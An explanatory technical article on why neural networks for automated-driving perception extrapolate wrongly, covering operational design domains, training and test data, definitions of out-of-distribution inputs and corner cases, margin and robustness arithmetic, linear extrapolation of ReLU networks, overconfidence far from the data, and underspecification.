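# Specification and data-coverage gaps behind extrapolation errors in neural networks for driving perception

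## How a driving perception network is built, trained and tested

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images or laser scanner points, into a description of the road scene, including where there are pedestrians, stop signs and free road. Vehicles with automated driving functions brake and steer based on this description. Engineers train the network rather than write its rules by hand. They record many scenes, pay people to label what each one contains, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels.

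A driving perception network can reproduce every label in its training data and still fail on a slightly different image. Many such failures come from two kinds of gap. A specification gap is a difference between what people want the network to do and what they wrote down, labelled or rewarded in training. A coverage gap is a condition that the vehicle must handle but that appears too rarely in the data, or not at all. Either gap can make the network extrapolate, which here means producing an output for an input whose correct output the training data do not determine.

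### A pedestrian detector and its domain

A small self-driving vehicle might carry passengers through one city at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain, but never in snow. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a network that has to find pedestrians. The limits on place, speed, time of day and weather make up the vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition that the car industry commonly uses, from the standard SAE J3016: the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can concern the environment, the place, the time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A real domain can be very narrow. A sample entry in Standardland's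 terminology database, *ODD*, describes a vehicle that operates only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle has to detect when its conditions no longer hold, and then hand over to a driver or bring itself to a safe state.

People write an ODD in words, while the network receives numbers. "Rain" covers drizzle and cloudburst, and the word fixes nothing about how wet asphalt reflects a headlight into the lens. Abrecht and colleagues, all engineers at Bosch, therefore keep two distributions apart: how often the conditions named in the ODD occur in the world, and how often particular pixel patterns reach the sensor. (How far anyone can write such a domain down at all is a hard question of its own.)

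### From a camera frame to the brakes

A woman steps off the kerb between two parked cars, 30 metres ahead. The car's camera delivers a frame of, say, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, so the frame contains about 6.2 million numbers. Some cameras have a much higher resolution. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reports 17 megapixels for the cameras of its sixth-generation vehicles.

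The numbers pass through a stack of layers, and each layer consists of many simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

This cut-off at zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose a unit has two inputs, the brightness of a pixel and of its right-hand neighbour, with weights −1 and +1 and $b = -0.2$. If the left pixel is dark (0.3) and the right one is bright (0.9), the sum is 0.4, and the unit outputs 0.4. If the two pixels are swapped, the sum is −0.8, and the unit outputs 0. The unit therefore responds only to an edge from dark to bright. Without the cut-off, any stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which is too simple a function to tell people from lamp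 posts. With it, the network computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at their edges. Many current networks use smoother versions of the ReLU and other kinds of layer, but their basic components are still weighted sums followed by a nonlinear function.

Units in early layers mostly respond to edges and textures. Later layers combine these responses over larger parts of the image. For each of thousands of candidate positions, the last layer outputs four numbers that place a box and one raw score $z$ for each class of object. The formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts each score to a confidence between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. Ordinary code then discards boxes below a threshold, often about 0.5, and where several boxes overlap heavily it keeps the one with the highest confidence. An entry in the resulting list might give the class "pedestrian", a confidence of 0.88 and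 the box's pixel coordinates. Engineers have to check separately whether this confidence can be read as a probability, meaning that about 88 of 100 such boxes really contain a person.

A box in an image gives an object's direction but not its distance. The vehicle can estimate the distance from the point where the woman's feet meet the road, from another network trained to estimate depth, or from another sensor. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. If the woman moves 14 cm between frames and the camera takes ten frames a second, she is walking at 1.4 m/s. Many trackers require two or three matching detections before treating an object as real. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) call the result the world model, which is typically a list of the road users around the vehicle with their current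 states. The planning software uses this list to predict that the woman will be in the lane within two seconds, and brakes.

### What a missed person and a phantom person cost

Hoss and colleagues mention that the list can give too low a speed, class a pedestrian as a cyclist, or omit a road user. A real object that perception misses is a false negative, and a listed object that does not exist is a false positive, or ghost object. They report that a draft of the voluntary safety standard UL 4600 requires manufacturers to give at least the rates of these two errors as evidence that perception works acceptably.

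At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the vehicle needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and it travels another 7 metres first if tracking, planning and brakes take half a second to respond. It therefore stops after 23 metres, 7 metres short of the woman. If the detector misses her in the first ten frames, which span one second, the vehicle travels 14 metres further before it starts braking. It then has only 9 metres left and hits her at about 33 km/h. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described a similar case, an object appearing from behind a parked car, and said that "milliseconds really matter", in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

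A phantom person does less harm on average than a missed one, but it can still be dangerous. Suppose the vehicle makes the same full stop for a shadow while a car follows one second behind. If that car's driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes equally hard, the car needs 7 metres more than it has and hits the vehicle from behind. Phantoms that last less time cause jolts that may injure a standing passenger. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 helps the detector find more half-hidden people, but it also mistakes more shadows for people. No threshold removes both errors as long as some shadows score higher than some people.

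### Perception in vehicles on the road in 2026

The textbook driving system chains together a separate detector, tracker and planner, but developers now depart from this layout to different degrees. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry early on used separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, an approach Waymo has dropped in favor of fewer, larger models. Its cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar feed a single encoder, which still outputs explicit objects, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Training signals run through the whole model end to end, and a separate layer checks every planned path before the vehicle follows it. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes "a camera-only architecture with neural networks" that learn from its customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's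 head of driving software, says the company trains everything from sensor input to control as one network, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports unsupervised robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston from April 2026, but the driving software in customers' cars still requires an attentive driver, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end stack, which does the core driving, with a classical perception-and-planning stack that runs beside it as a safeguard.

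All of this information comes from companies with a commercial interest, and it describes designs rather than error rates. The choice of design affects what an engineer can observe. If a system keeps an explicit list of objects, a test can count the pedestrians missing from it. In a pure end-to-end network, a missed pedestrian may show up only as a planned path that fails to slow the car. But all of these designs learn from data, so any of them can inherit the gaps in that data.

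### Weights, loss and training

A detector has millions of weights or more, and at the start they are random. Training needs labelled examples, images $x_i$ on which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian, and a loss, a formula that turns the mismatch between output and label into one number. A common choice for the class score is the negative logarithm of the confidence that the network gave to the correct answer. A real pedestrian at confidence 0.88 costs 0.13, and one at 0.05, practically a miss, costs 3.0. With $N$ examples, labels $y_i$, the network $f_w$ and the loss $\ell$, training searches for weights $w$ that make the average small:

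$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_w(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Engineers train the network by gradient descent. For a small batch of examples, the software computes how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this perhaps hundreds of thousands of times. A requirement affects the weights only if the engineers express it in the labels or the loss, or build it into the architecture.

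Averaging the loss also gives common situations more weight than rare ones, a priority that nobody chose. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians are crouching beside a parked car at night, and that the network assigns each of them a confidence of 0.05 and everyone else 0.88. Those 200 pedestrians add 0.006 to the average loss. The optimiser could remove that amount by learning to detect crouching people, or reduce the loss about as much by raising its confidence on everyone else from 0.880 to 0.885, which makes nobody safer. A large network can often do both, but it still learns about crouching people at night only from what those 200 examples happen to show.

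Abrecht and colleagues describe the mismatch in terms of risk. Safety engineers usually calculate risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) times severity (how bad the outcome would be). Standard losses weight each example equally, so they account for exposure but not severity. Engineers can account for severity by giving dangerous cases larger weights, or by showing the network those cases more often than they occur, provided they know which cases are dangerous and have some examples.

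### Data splits and the limits of an average

Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to update the network's weights. They use the validation set to compare versions of the network, decide when to stop training and choose settings such as the confidence threshold. They hold back the test set for a final measurement, because a score on data that influenced any earlier choice tends to overstate the network's performance.

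Using the final score to predict performance on the road assumes that all three sets, and everything the vehicle will later encounter, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If they are, the test-set average is an unbiased and precise estimate of the average on the road. With 10,000 test pedestrians and a detection rate of 99.3 per cent, for example, the sampling error is under 0.2 percentage points.

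Only the average is that precise. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 are people crouching beside a parked car at night, and the detector finds 99.5 per cent of the others. Its overall rate is 99.5 per cent if it also finds all 20, and 99.3 per cent if it misses them all. That difference looks like ordinary variation between two training runs. Reporting the 20 separately is of limited help, because a detector that misses 14 per cent of such people would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. The overall rate also doesn't account for position, so missing a pedestrian on the far pavement lowers it as much as missing one in front of the bumper. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare, severe event can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one, and that driving has a long tail of rare events whose combined probability is too large to neglect.

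The assumption seldom holds exactly. Consecutive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so a developer who shuffles single frames into the three sets ends up testing on scenes very similar to those in training. Splitting by whole drives avoids this. Recordings also cover only the streets and seasons in which the test vehicles drove, and conditions change over time. Abrecht and colleagues name aging sensors and the arrival of electric scooters, whose riders are absent from many datasets, so a detector would generally class them as pedestrians. A scooter rider moves several times faster than someone walking, and a planner that predicts a walking pace for the rider will brake too late. Such differences between the mix of inputs in development and the mix on the road are called distribution shift. In the extreme case, the vehicle meets an out-of-distribution input, which the process behind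 the training data would have produced very rarely or never.

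## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Almost no frame that a car's camera records on the road matches a training frame value for value. What matters is which new frames are risky for the network, and researchers have drawn that line in four different places. They count an input as outside the training data if it lies

- outside the convex hull of the training points, which is the region made up of all their weighted averages;
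- where the training distribution puts almost no probability;
- far from every training example in the network's feature space, whose coordinates are the outputs of one of its later layers;
- outside what a person would find familiar, because it shows a new kind of object or situation.

The same road scene often lies outside the training data under one of these definitions and inside it under another. A well-known dispute over whether neural networks extrapolate at all was largely about which definition to use and in which coordinates to apply it.

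### The convex hull in high dimension

The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. In general, a new point $x$ lies in the hull of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if there are weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and give $x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$ dimensions, so the definition also covers images. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as the case where a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolation as the case where it falls outside. They argue that above about 100 dimensions interpolation almost never happens.

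Their starting point is a theorem about random points. Draw $N$ training points and one new point uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As they print the result, when $d$ grows,

$$P(\text{new point in hull}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

For $d = 100$, $2^{50}$ is about $1.13 \times 10^{15}$, and dividing by 100 gives about $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ points. A thousand cars, each recording ten frames a second day and night, would need 36 years to collect that many images. Even a patch of 6 by 6 colour pixels has 108 values, more than the 100 assumed here.

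The printed threshold is far too low, however. Balestriero and colleagues credit it to Bárány and Füredi (1988), but that paper, *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, proves a different result. It shows that at roughly $2^{d/2}$ points, it stops being nearly certain that every point is a corner of the hull, with none inside the hull of the others. It takes far more points for the hull to contain one particular new point. A short proof in Sidorov (2018), *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, implies that the hull of $N$ points contains it with probability at most $N/2^d$. The argument assigns each training point a small ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the big ball to that point. Together the small balls cover the hull, and each fills at most $1/2^d$ of the big ball because its radius is at most half as long. With $1.1 \times 10^{13}$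 points in 100 dimensions, the probability is below $10^{-17}$.

The two thresholds differ for the same reason that two pupils in a class are more likely to share a birthday than one is to share the teacher's. Each of $N$ points has a chance of at most $N/2^d$ of lying in the convex hull of the others, and the total, $N^2/2^d$, reaches 1 only at $N = 2^{d/2}$. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) quotes a result by Pivovarov that filling most of the ball takes about $d^{d/2}$ points, and gives a figure of about $2.14^d$ for a cube. Both results hold in the limit of large $d$, but they roughly suggest $10^{100}$ points for the ball and $10^{33}$ for the cube in 100 dimensions. Correcting the theorem therefore strengthens the conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues drew from it.

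Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so they also counted how many test images from standard collections lay inside the hull. With small patches of up to 147 pixel values, the share fell to almost nothing. Using a trained network's features instead of pixels did not help much. With 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 90 per cent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull, but the share fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30.

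In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured how far test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, every test image was outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units from the hull, which is 13,621 units across at its widest. The two most similar training images were 701 units apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set and distinguishes it from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

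Being inside the hull is no guarantee of safety either. Uniform haze replaces each pixel value $x$ by $tx + (1-t)g$, where $g$ is the grey of the haze and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. A hazy image is therefore a weighted average of the clear image and a plain grey one. If an engineer adds a single plain grey frame to the training set, every uniformly hazed copy of every training image falls inside the hull, although the network has never trained on a pedestrian in haze. With $t = 0.1$ and $g = 0.7$, an edge from 0.3 to 0.9 shrinks to one from 0.66 to 0.72, too faint for a unit that needs a difference of 0.2 before it responds. (Real fog thickens with distance, so the argument is only approximate there.)

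### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but rejects the conclusion. To illustrate his objection, suppose two training points lie on a circle of radius 1, at 0 and 60 degrees, and a new point lies on it at 30 degrees. In the plane, the new point is 0.13 outside the training points' hull, which is the chord joining them, but when the points are described by angle alone, it is midway between them. More training points on the circle would bring the hull closer, but the new point would stay outside unless it coincided with one of them.

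He suspected that a trained network's features resemble the circle, with many numbers that vary along only a few underlying directions. To test this, he trained small networks with 128 units in the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those 128 values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstructs them, and fed the reconstruction back into the classifier. With 8 values, and in some cases 4, the classifier was about as accurate as before. In these small spaces, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 16 values, about half did.

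Whether an input lies inside the hull thus depends on the coordinates. Yousefzadeh looked for a low-dimensional space in which test images fall inside the hull and found none, even in a 64-dimensional layer. But he used the layer's 64 values directly as coordinates, and his test would miss a curved surface in that space just as it misses the circle.

Because half the test images in the 16-value space were inside the hull and half outside, Bonnasse-Gahot could also check whether hull membership matters. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership, which mattered little and had no reliable effect across networks and datasets. An image just outside the hull but close to a training example was more likely to be classified correctly than one inside the hull but far from any example. This pattern did not hold for some distance measures in his weakest networks.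 His networks were tiny compared with those used for driving, and both sides of the dispute used test images from the same source as the training images, so neither tested anything like a new kind of road user.

If extrapolation means falling outside the convex hull of the training data, the term applies to nearly every image a network will ever process, so it cannot single out the risky ones. Balestriero and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call for a better geometric definition. In Bonnasse-Gahot's results, extrapolation is a matter of degree and grows with distance from the training examples. But distance is only a proxy for whether the training data determine the correct output, which is what matters for a pedestrian detector. A nearby training example helps determine that output only if it calls for the same one.

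### Probability and feature distance

The second definition uses probability. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as a new observation $\tilde{x}$ with correct label $\tilde{y}$ for which $P(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$ under the training data. They distinguish semantic corner cases from covariate ones. For a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes in good weather, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case, because the object is new but the image as a whole looks ordinary. Heavy fog would be a covariate corner case, because the whole image looks different but every object in it has a known label. Under this definition, a condition stops being a corner case once engineers add enough examples of it to the training set.

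A finite training set, taken literally, gives probability zero to every image that is not in it. Scoring new images therefore requires smoothing the data into a density, which depends on the choice of coordinates and can mislead in high dimensions. Suppose 100 independent features each follow a standard normal distribution. The density peaks where all of them are zero. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 100 from that peak, and the density at the sample is about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$, times the peak value. An image that was average in every feature would get the best possible score, although samples almost never fall near it.

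In practice, Schmidt and colleagues estimate density in feature space, which brings the second definition close to the third. They average each feature over the image, then either fit a mixture of bell curves to the training values or measure the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. They evaluate each method by how often it ranks a random shifted image as stranger than a random Cityscapes image, where 50 per cent is chance. The bell-curve method reached 99.9 per cent for real images of fog, rain, snow and night, but only 84.5 per cent for simulated fog on Cityscapes scenes.

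Much of that weakness came from thin fog. The score was right 68 per cent of the time when visibility was about 600 metres, and 98.5 per cent of the time when it was about 150 metres. The study also measured how well two networks labelled each pixel, using the overlap between their labelled regions and the true ones. From the thinnest fog to the densest, one network's overlap fell from 75.8 to 68.5 per cent and the other's from 58.8 to 51.9 per cent. Feature distance therefore grew as the labelling got worse, but three levels of fog from one simulator are weak evidence for a general rule.

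### Corner cases from pixel to scenario

Engineers also sort unusual inputs by what a person would notice about them. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, use five levels, ordered by how hard they expect detection to be:

- **Pixel level:** something disturbs the image itself, either everywhere, as when the low sun blinds the camera, or in one spot, as with dead pixels or a leaf on the windscreen.
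- **Domain level:** the surroundings change but objects keep their meaning. Examples are snow piled along the streets, left-hand traffic beyond the Channel Tunnel, and countryside for a network trained in cities.
- **Object level:** an unfamiliar object appears, such as a bear in a residential street or a person with a wheeled walking frame.
- **Scene level:** known objects appear in an unusual place, like a tree lying across the road, or in unusual numbers, like a demonstration.
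- **Scenario level:** the difficulty lies in a sequence of frames, as when a person steps out from behind a parked trailer.

A later version by Heidecker and colleagues, reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), also covers lidar and divides the pixel level into hardware problems, such as a broken lens, and physical problems, such as dirt on the lens.

The levels give a recording team a useful list of what to record, but they depend little on what the data already contain. Breitenstein and colleagues list overtaking a cyclist as a "risky scenario", a category they define as already observed. They also list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, though Schmidt and colleagues object that BMW and Daimler have systems that drive by themselves only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues match the pixel and domain levels to covariate corner cases and the object level to semantic ones.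 Scene-level cases are harder to place, because a tree on the road is a problem only for a network that relies on where trees usually stand. Part of the scenario level concerns cautious driving rather than perception.

### Shifts in the mix of inputs

Distribution shift can cause errors even when no single input is unusual. Suppose a certain blurred outline is four times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a lamp post. If lamp posts outnumber pedestrians nine to one in the training data, 4 in 13 such outlines (31 per cent) are pedestrians. Outside a school, where the two are equally common, 4 in 5 are. A network that learned to output 0.31 for this outline will still do so there, and a detection threshold of 0.5 will discard the pedestrian, unless something else in the image indicates the school.

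In label shift, the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same as before. In covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the correct output for any given image does not. In concept shift, the correct output itself changes, for example when new labelling rules give scooter riders their own class.

Abrecht and colleagues instead classify shifts by whether they start in the distribution of road conditions or of sensor data. A shift in road conditions, such as more snow, also changes the sensor data, but a shift that starts in the sensor data, such as one caused by a different lens, leaves road conditions unchanged. They also separate shift over time from domain mismatch, which arises when the development data come from a different source than the data the car will process.

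Road conditions and pixels can each differ from the training data at release or change later. Over time, electric scooters changed road conditions, and an ageing sensor changes the pixels. Training data from another region differ in road conditions, and data from another camera or a simulator differ in pixels. A team can look for these differences before release by comparing its training data with recordings from the production car, but it cannot record changes that have not happened yet.

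### Five inputs under the four definitions

The table shows how each definition treats five possible inputs to a detector trained on clear-weather images from one camera model, none of which show scooter riders.

| Input | Pixel hull | Training distribution | Feature distance | To a person | Corner-case level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric-scooter rider | outside | new label, ordinary image | possibly small | new or familiar, depending on the year | object |
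| Pedestrian in fog | outside, or inside in even haze | known label, improbable image | grows with the fog | familiar | domain |
| Overturned lorry | outside | known label, improbable view | uncertain | unusual but clear | object or scene |
| Stop sign with stickers | outside | known label, improbable detail | small for the whole image | familiar | no clear place |
| New camera model | outside | known labels, improbable pixels | probably large | familiar | closest to domain |

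If the detector classes scooter riders as pedestrians, as Abrecht and colleagues expect, their features probably lie close to those of pedestrians, so feature distance would not flag them as new. The probability definition does count them as new, but only someone who already knows the correct label can apply it. Novelty to people is not a fixed standard either, since most city dwellers now know these scooters well. The relevant test is whether the list of labels and the training images include them.

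The lorry fits neither of the two formulas of Schmidt and colleagues. Their formula for the semantic case requires a label that is absent from the training data, but "lorry" is a common label. Their formula for the covariate case requires the whole image to look unusual, but most of this street looks normal. Their written description of the semantic case fits the lorry better, because it includes unfamiliar variants of known categories. The levels of Breitenstein and colleagues leave a similar gap, because their scene level covers known objects in unusual places and numbers, but not in unusual positions such as lying on one side.

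A 40-by-40-pixel sign fills 0.08 per cent of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame, so stickers on it barely change the average of the features over the whole image. Schmidt and colleagues pasted white boxes into images and could not reliably detect those that covered less than 0.7 per cent of the image. Measuring the distance to training examples using only the area around the sign may reveal random stickers, but an attacker can design a patch that moves the features towards those of another class, where the nearest training examples may be close. Abrecht and colleagues attribute such failures to brittleness, meaning that small changes in the input cause large changes in the output.

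By contrast, images from a new camera can lie far from the training data without causing errors. Schmidt and colleagues could tell A2D2, a set of German street scenes recorded with other cameras, from Cityscapes with a score of 99.9 per cent. But the two sets differ in location as well as camera, and the comparison did not include how well the networks labelled the A2D2 images. A manufacturer that plans to change cameras can check beforehand whether the new one causes more errors by driving the same streets with both cameras and comparing the detector's results.

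## Why a network that is right on its training data can be wrong close by

In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, errors became more common as inputs moved away from the training examples. But a network can also be wrong very close to an example it classifies correctly. Both kinds of error occur even in a network whose input is a single number.

### Three functions that fit the same four points

Suppose that a number $x$ describes the outline of an object, with low values for outlines that resemble a person and high values for outlines that resemble a post. The training set has two pedestrians, at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and two posts, at $x = 4$ and $x = 5$. A positive output means "pedestrian" and a negative one means "not a pedestrian". Training could end with any of these functions:

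$$f(x) = 3 - x$$

$$h(x) = 3 - x + 8\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4.25) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-4.5)]$$

$$g(x) = 3 - x + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$$

The function $f$ is a straight line. The three ReLU units in $h$ add a narrow spike between 4 and 4.5 and cancel out everywhere else. The single unit in $g$ bends the line upwards after 5.

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
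| $f(x)$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1.25 | −2 | −7 |
| $h(x)$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.75 | −2 | −7 |
| $g(x)$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1.25 | −2 | 8 |

All three functions have the same outputs at the four training points, so they have the same training loss, an average of 0.22 with the logarithmic loss described earlier. Multiplying each function by ten would bring the loss close to zero, but the three losses would still be equal, so they would give no basis for choosing among the functions.

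If the object at 4.25 is another post, $h$ makes an error between two training points. Its output is positive from about 4.14 to 4.33, although it classifies the posts on both sides correctly. A held-out test detects the spike only if some test posts fall inside it. If the test posts were spread evenly between 4 and 5, about one in five would, but if they all lay within 0.1 of 4 or 5, none would.

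The functions $f$ and $g$ diverge beyond the training data. At $x = 10$, $g$ outputs 8, which the sigmoid converts to 99.97 per cent confidence that the object is a pedestrian. At the same point, $f$ outputs −7, or 99.91 per cent confidence that it is not. At $x = 20$, $g$ outputs 28 and $f$ outputs −17. One of the two functions must be wrong, and its confidence rises with distance from the data.

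### Margin, slope and the safe radius

How far an input can move before its classification changes depends on its margin and on the slope of the function. The margin is the distance of the output from zero, $|F(x)|$ for a function $F$. If the slope is nowhere steeper than $L$ between $x$ and a nearby point $x'$, then

$$|F(x') - F(x)| \le L\,|x' - x|.$$

To change sign, the output has to move by at least the margin. It therefore keeps its sign as long as $x'$ is closer to $x$ than

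$$r = \frac{|F(x)|}{L}.$$

For $f$ at $x = 4$, the margin is 1 and the slope is 1 in size, so the safe radius is 1. This is exact, because $f$ reaches zero at $x = 3$. For $h$ at the same point, the margin is also 1, but the slope just to the right is $-1 + 8 = 7$. The safe radius is therefore 1/7, and $h$ crosses zero at 4 + 1/7, or about 4.14. On the far side of the spike, $h$ falls with a slope of 9. Using 9, the steepest slope anywhere, would give a radius of 1/9, which is valid but smaller than necessary. Methods that prove local robustness for real networks also need a slope bound that is both valid and tight, which is similarly hard to find.

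High confidence does not imply a large safe radius. Multiplying $h$ by ten raises its confidence that the object at $x = 4$ is a post from 73 to 99.995 per cent. But it also makes every slope ten times as steep, so the radius stays at 1/7.

Many small changes to an image can add up. A patch 40 pixels wide and 80 high has 9,600 colour values between 0 and 1. Suppose the network is linear around this patch, each value has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 1. Shifting every value by 0.0105, less than three of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file, changes the output by about 1 if all the shifts push it the same way, which is enough to cancel the margin. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel out and the output changes by only about 0.01. A network can therefore be stable under ordinary camera noise and still be wrong on a very similar image.

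An attacker who knows the network's weights, or can estimate them from a similar network, can exploit this by choosing changes that all push the output in the wrong direction. On a real street nobody can alter every pixel, but a printed patch or sticker can alter a few of them strongly. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, report that researchers have demonstrated patch attacks on several driving perception systems. They suspect that part of the weakness comes from the high-dimensional, nearly linear boundaries between classes and not simply from poor training. If so, more data of the usual kind would not remove it. Training on attacked images reduces the problem but has a drawback that is better discussed with the other remedies.

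### Straight lines beyond the training range

A ReLU network consists of finitely many flat pieces. Anyone who moves away from the data in a straight line eventually reaches the last piece, and from there on the output follows a straight line too. This alone does not tell how soon the straight part begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate for an idealised case. Their Theorem 1 covers a network with two layers, trained with squared loss in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. There the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. For every direction $v$ from the origin there is then a constant slope $\beta_v$, such that for any step $s > 0$

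$$\left| \frac{F(tv + sv) - F(tv)}{s} - \beta_v \right| < \epsilon$$

once the distance $t$ is of the order of $1/\epsilon$. Ten times as far out, the slope is about ten times closer to its final value.

Real networks are finite and usually deeper, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But Xu and colleagues also trained small networks of varying depth, width and learning rate on simple mathematical functions, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. Every fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately beyond the training data. The networks extrapolated linear functions well under many settings but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

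This could affect distance estimation in a car. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears $3400/d$ pixels high at a distance of $d$ metres, or 85 pixels at 40 metres and 170 pixels at 20 metres. Suppose a network learns to estimate distance from height using only people between 20 and 40 metres away. At the near end of that range, the true distance falls by 0.118 metres for each additional pixel. A person 10 metres away is 340 pixels high, but a straight line continued from 170 pixels gives a distance of 20 − 170 × 0.118, or about 0 metres. The estimate is too low because the line keeps falling at the same rate as height increases, while the true curve flattens out.

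Even when the true relation is linear, a network can extrapolate it wrongly if the training data do not cover every direction. Xu and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that the same idealised network, given enough examples, learns a linear function everywhere if the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input dimensions to positive or negative values, or held one fixed, the extrapolation error grew much larger. They connect this with image collections in which camels appear only in deserts. Such collections lack certain combinations of features, and the network's output for those combinations can be wrong even though each feature appears separately in the training data.

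### Confidence far from the data

The behaviour of $g$ at $x = 10$ also has a general form. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider classifiers that turn one score per class into confidences with the softmax formula

$$\text{confidence in class } k = \frac{e^{F_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(x)}}.$$

When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays on one flat piece, where every class score changes linearly with $\alpha$. The score with the largest slope then exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the network's confidence in that class tends to 1. The proof holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have exactly the same weights on that piece, a condition trained networks almost always meet. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common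 correction for overconfidence, only increases the $\alpha$ needed to reach a given confidence.

Many detectors instead compute a separate sigmoid for each class. By the same reasoning, each confidence then tends to 1 or 0, depending on the sign of the slope. For a pedestrian, a confidence near 0 is the dangerous outcome, because the detector reports nothing and the score doesn't indicate any uncertainty.

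Pixel values have limits, so an image cannot be infinitely far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover images. They therefore took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network was 99.9 per cent confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they brought the values back into the permitted range, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the images still received a confidence above 95 per cent, depending on the dataset. Without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 95 per cent on its own test images to 80 per cent on photos of house numbers, which is still far too high because house numbers belong to none of its ten classes.

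Abrecht and colleagues raise a related objection to softmax confidence in driving. Softmax divides 100 per cent among the listed classes, which makes sense only if one of them is correct, and an object on an open road may belong to none of them.

### Networks with equal scores and different errors

Several functions can easily fit four data points. Large networks train on millions of images, but they also have millions of weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines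 things such as the starting weights.

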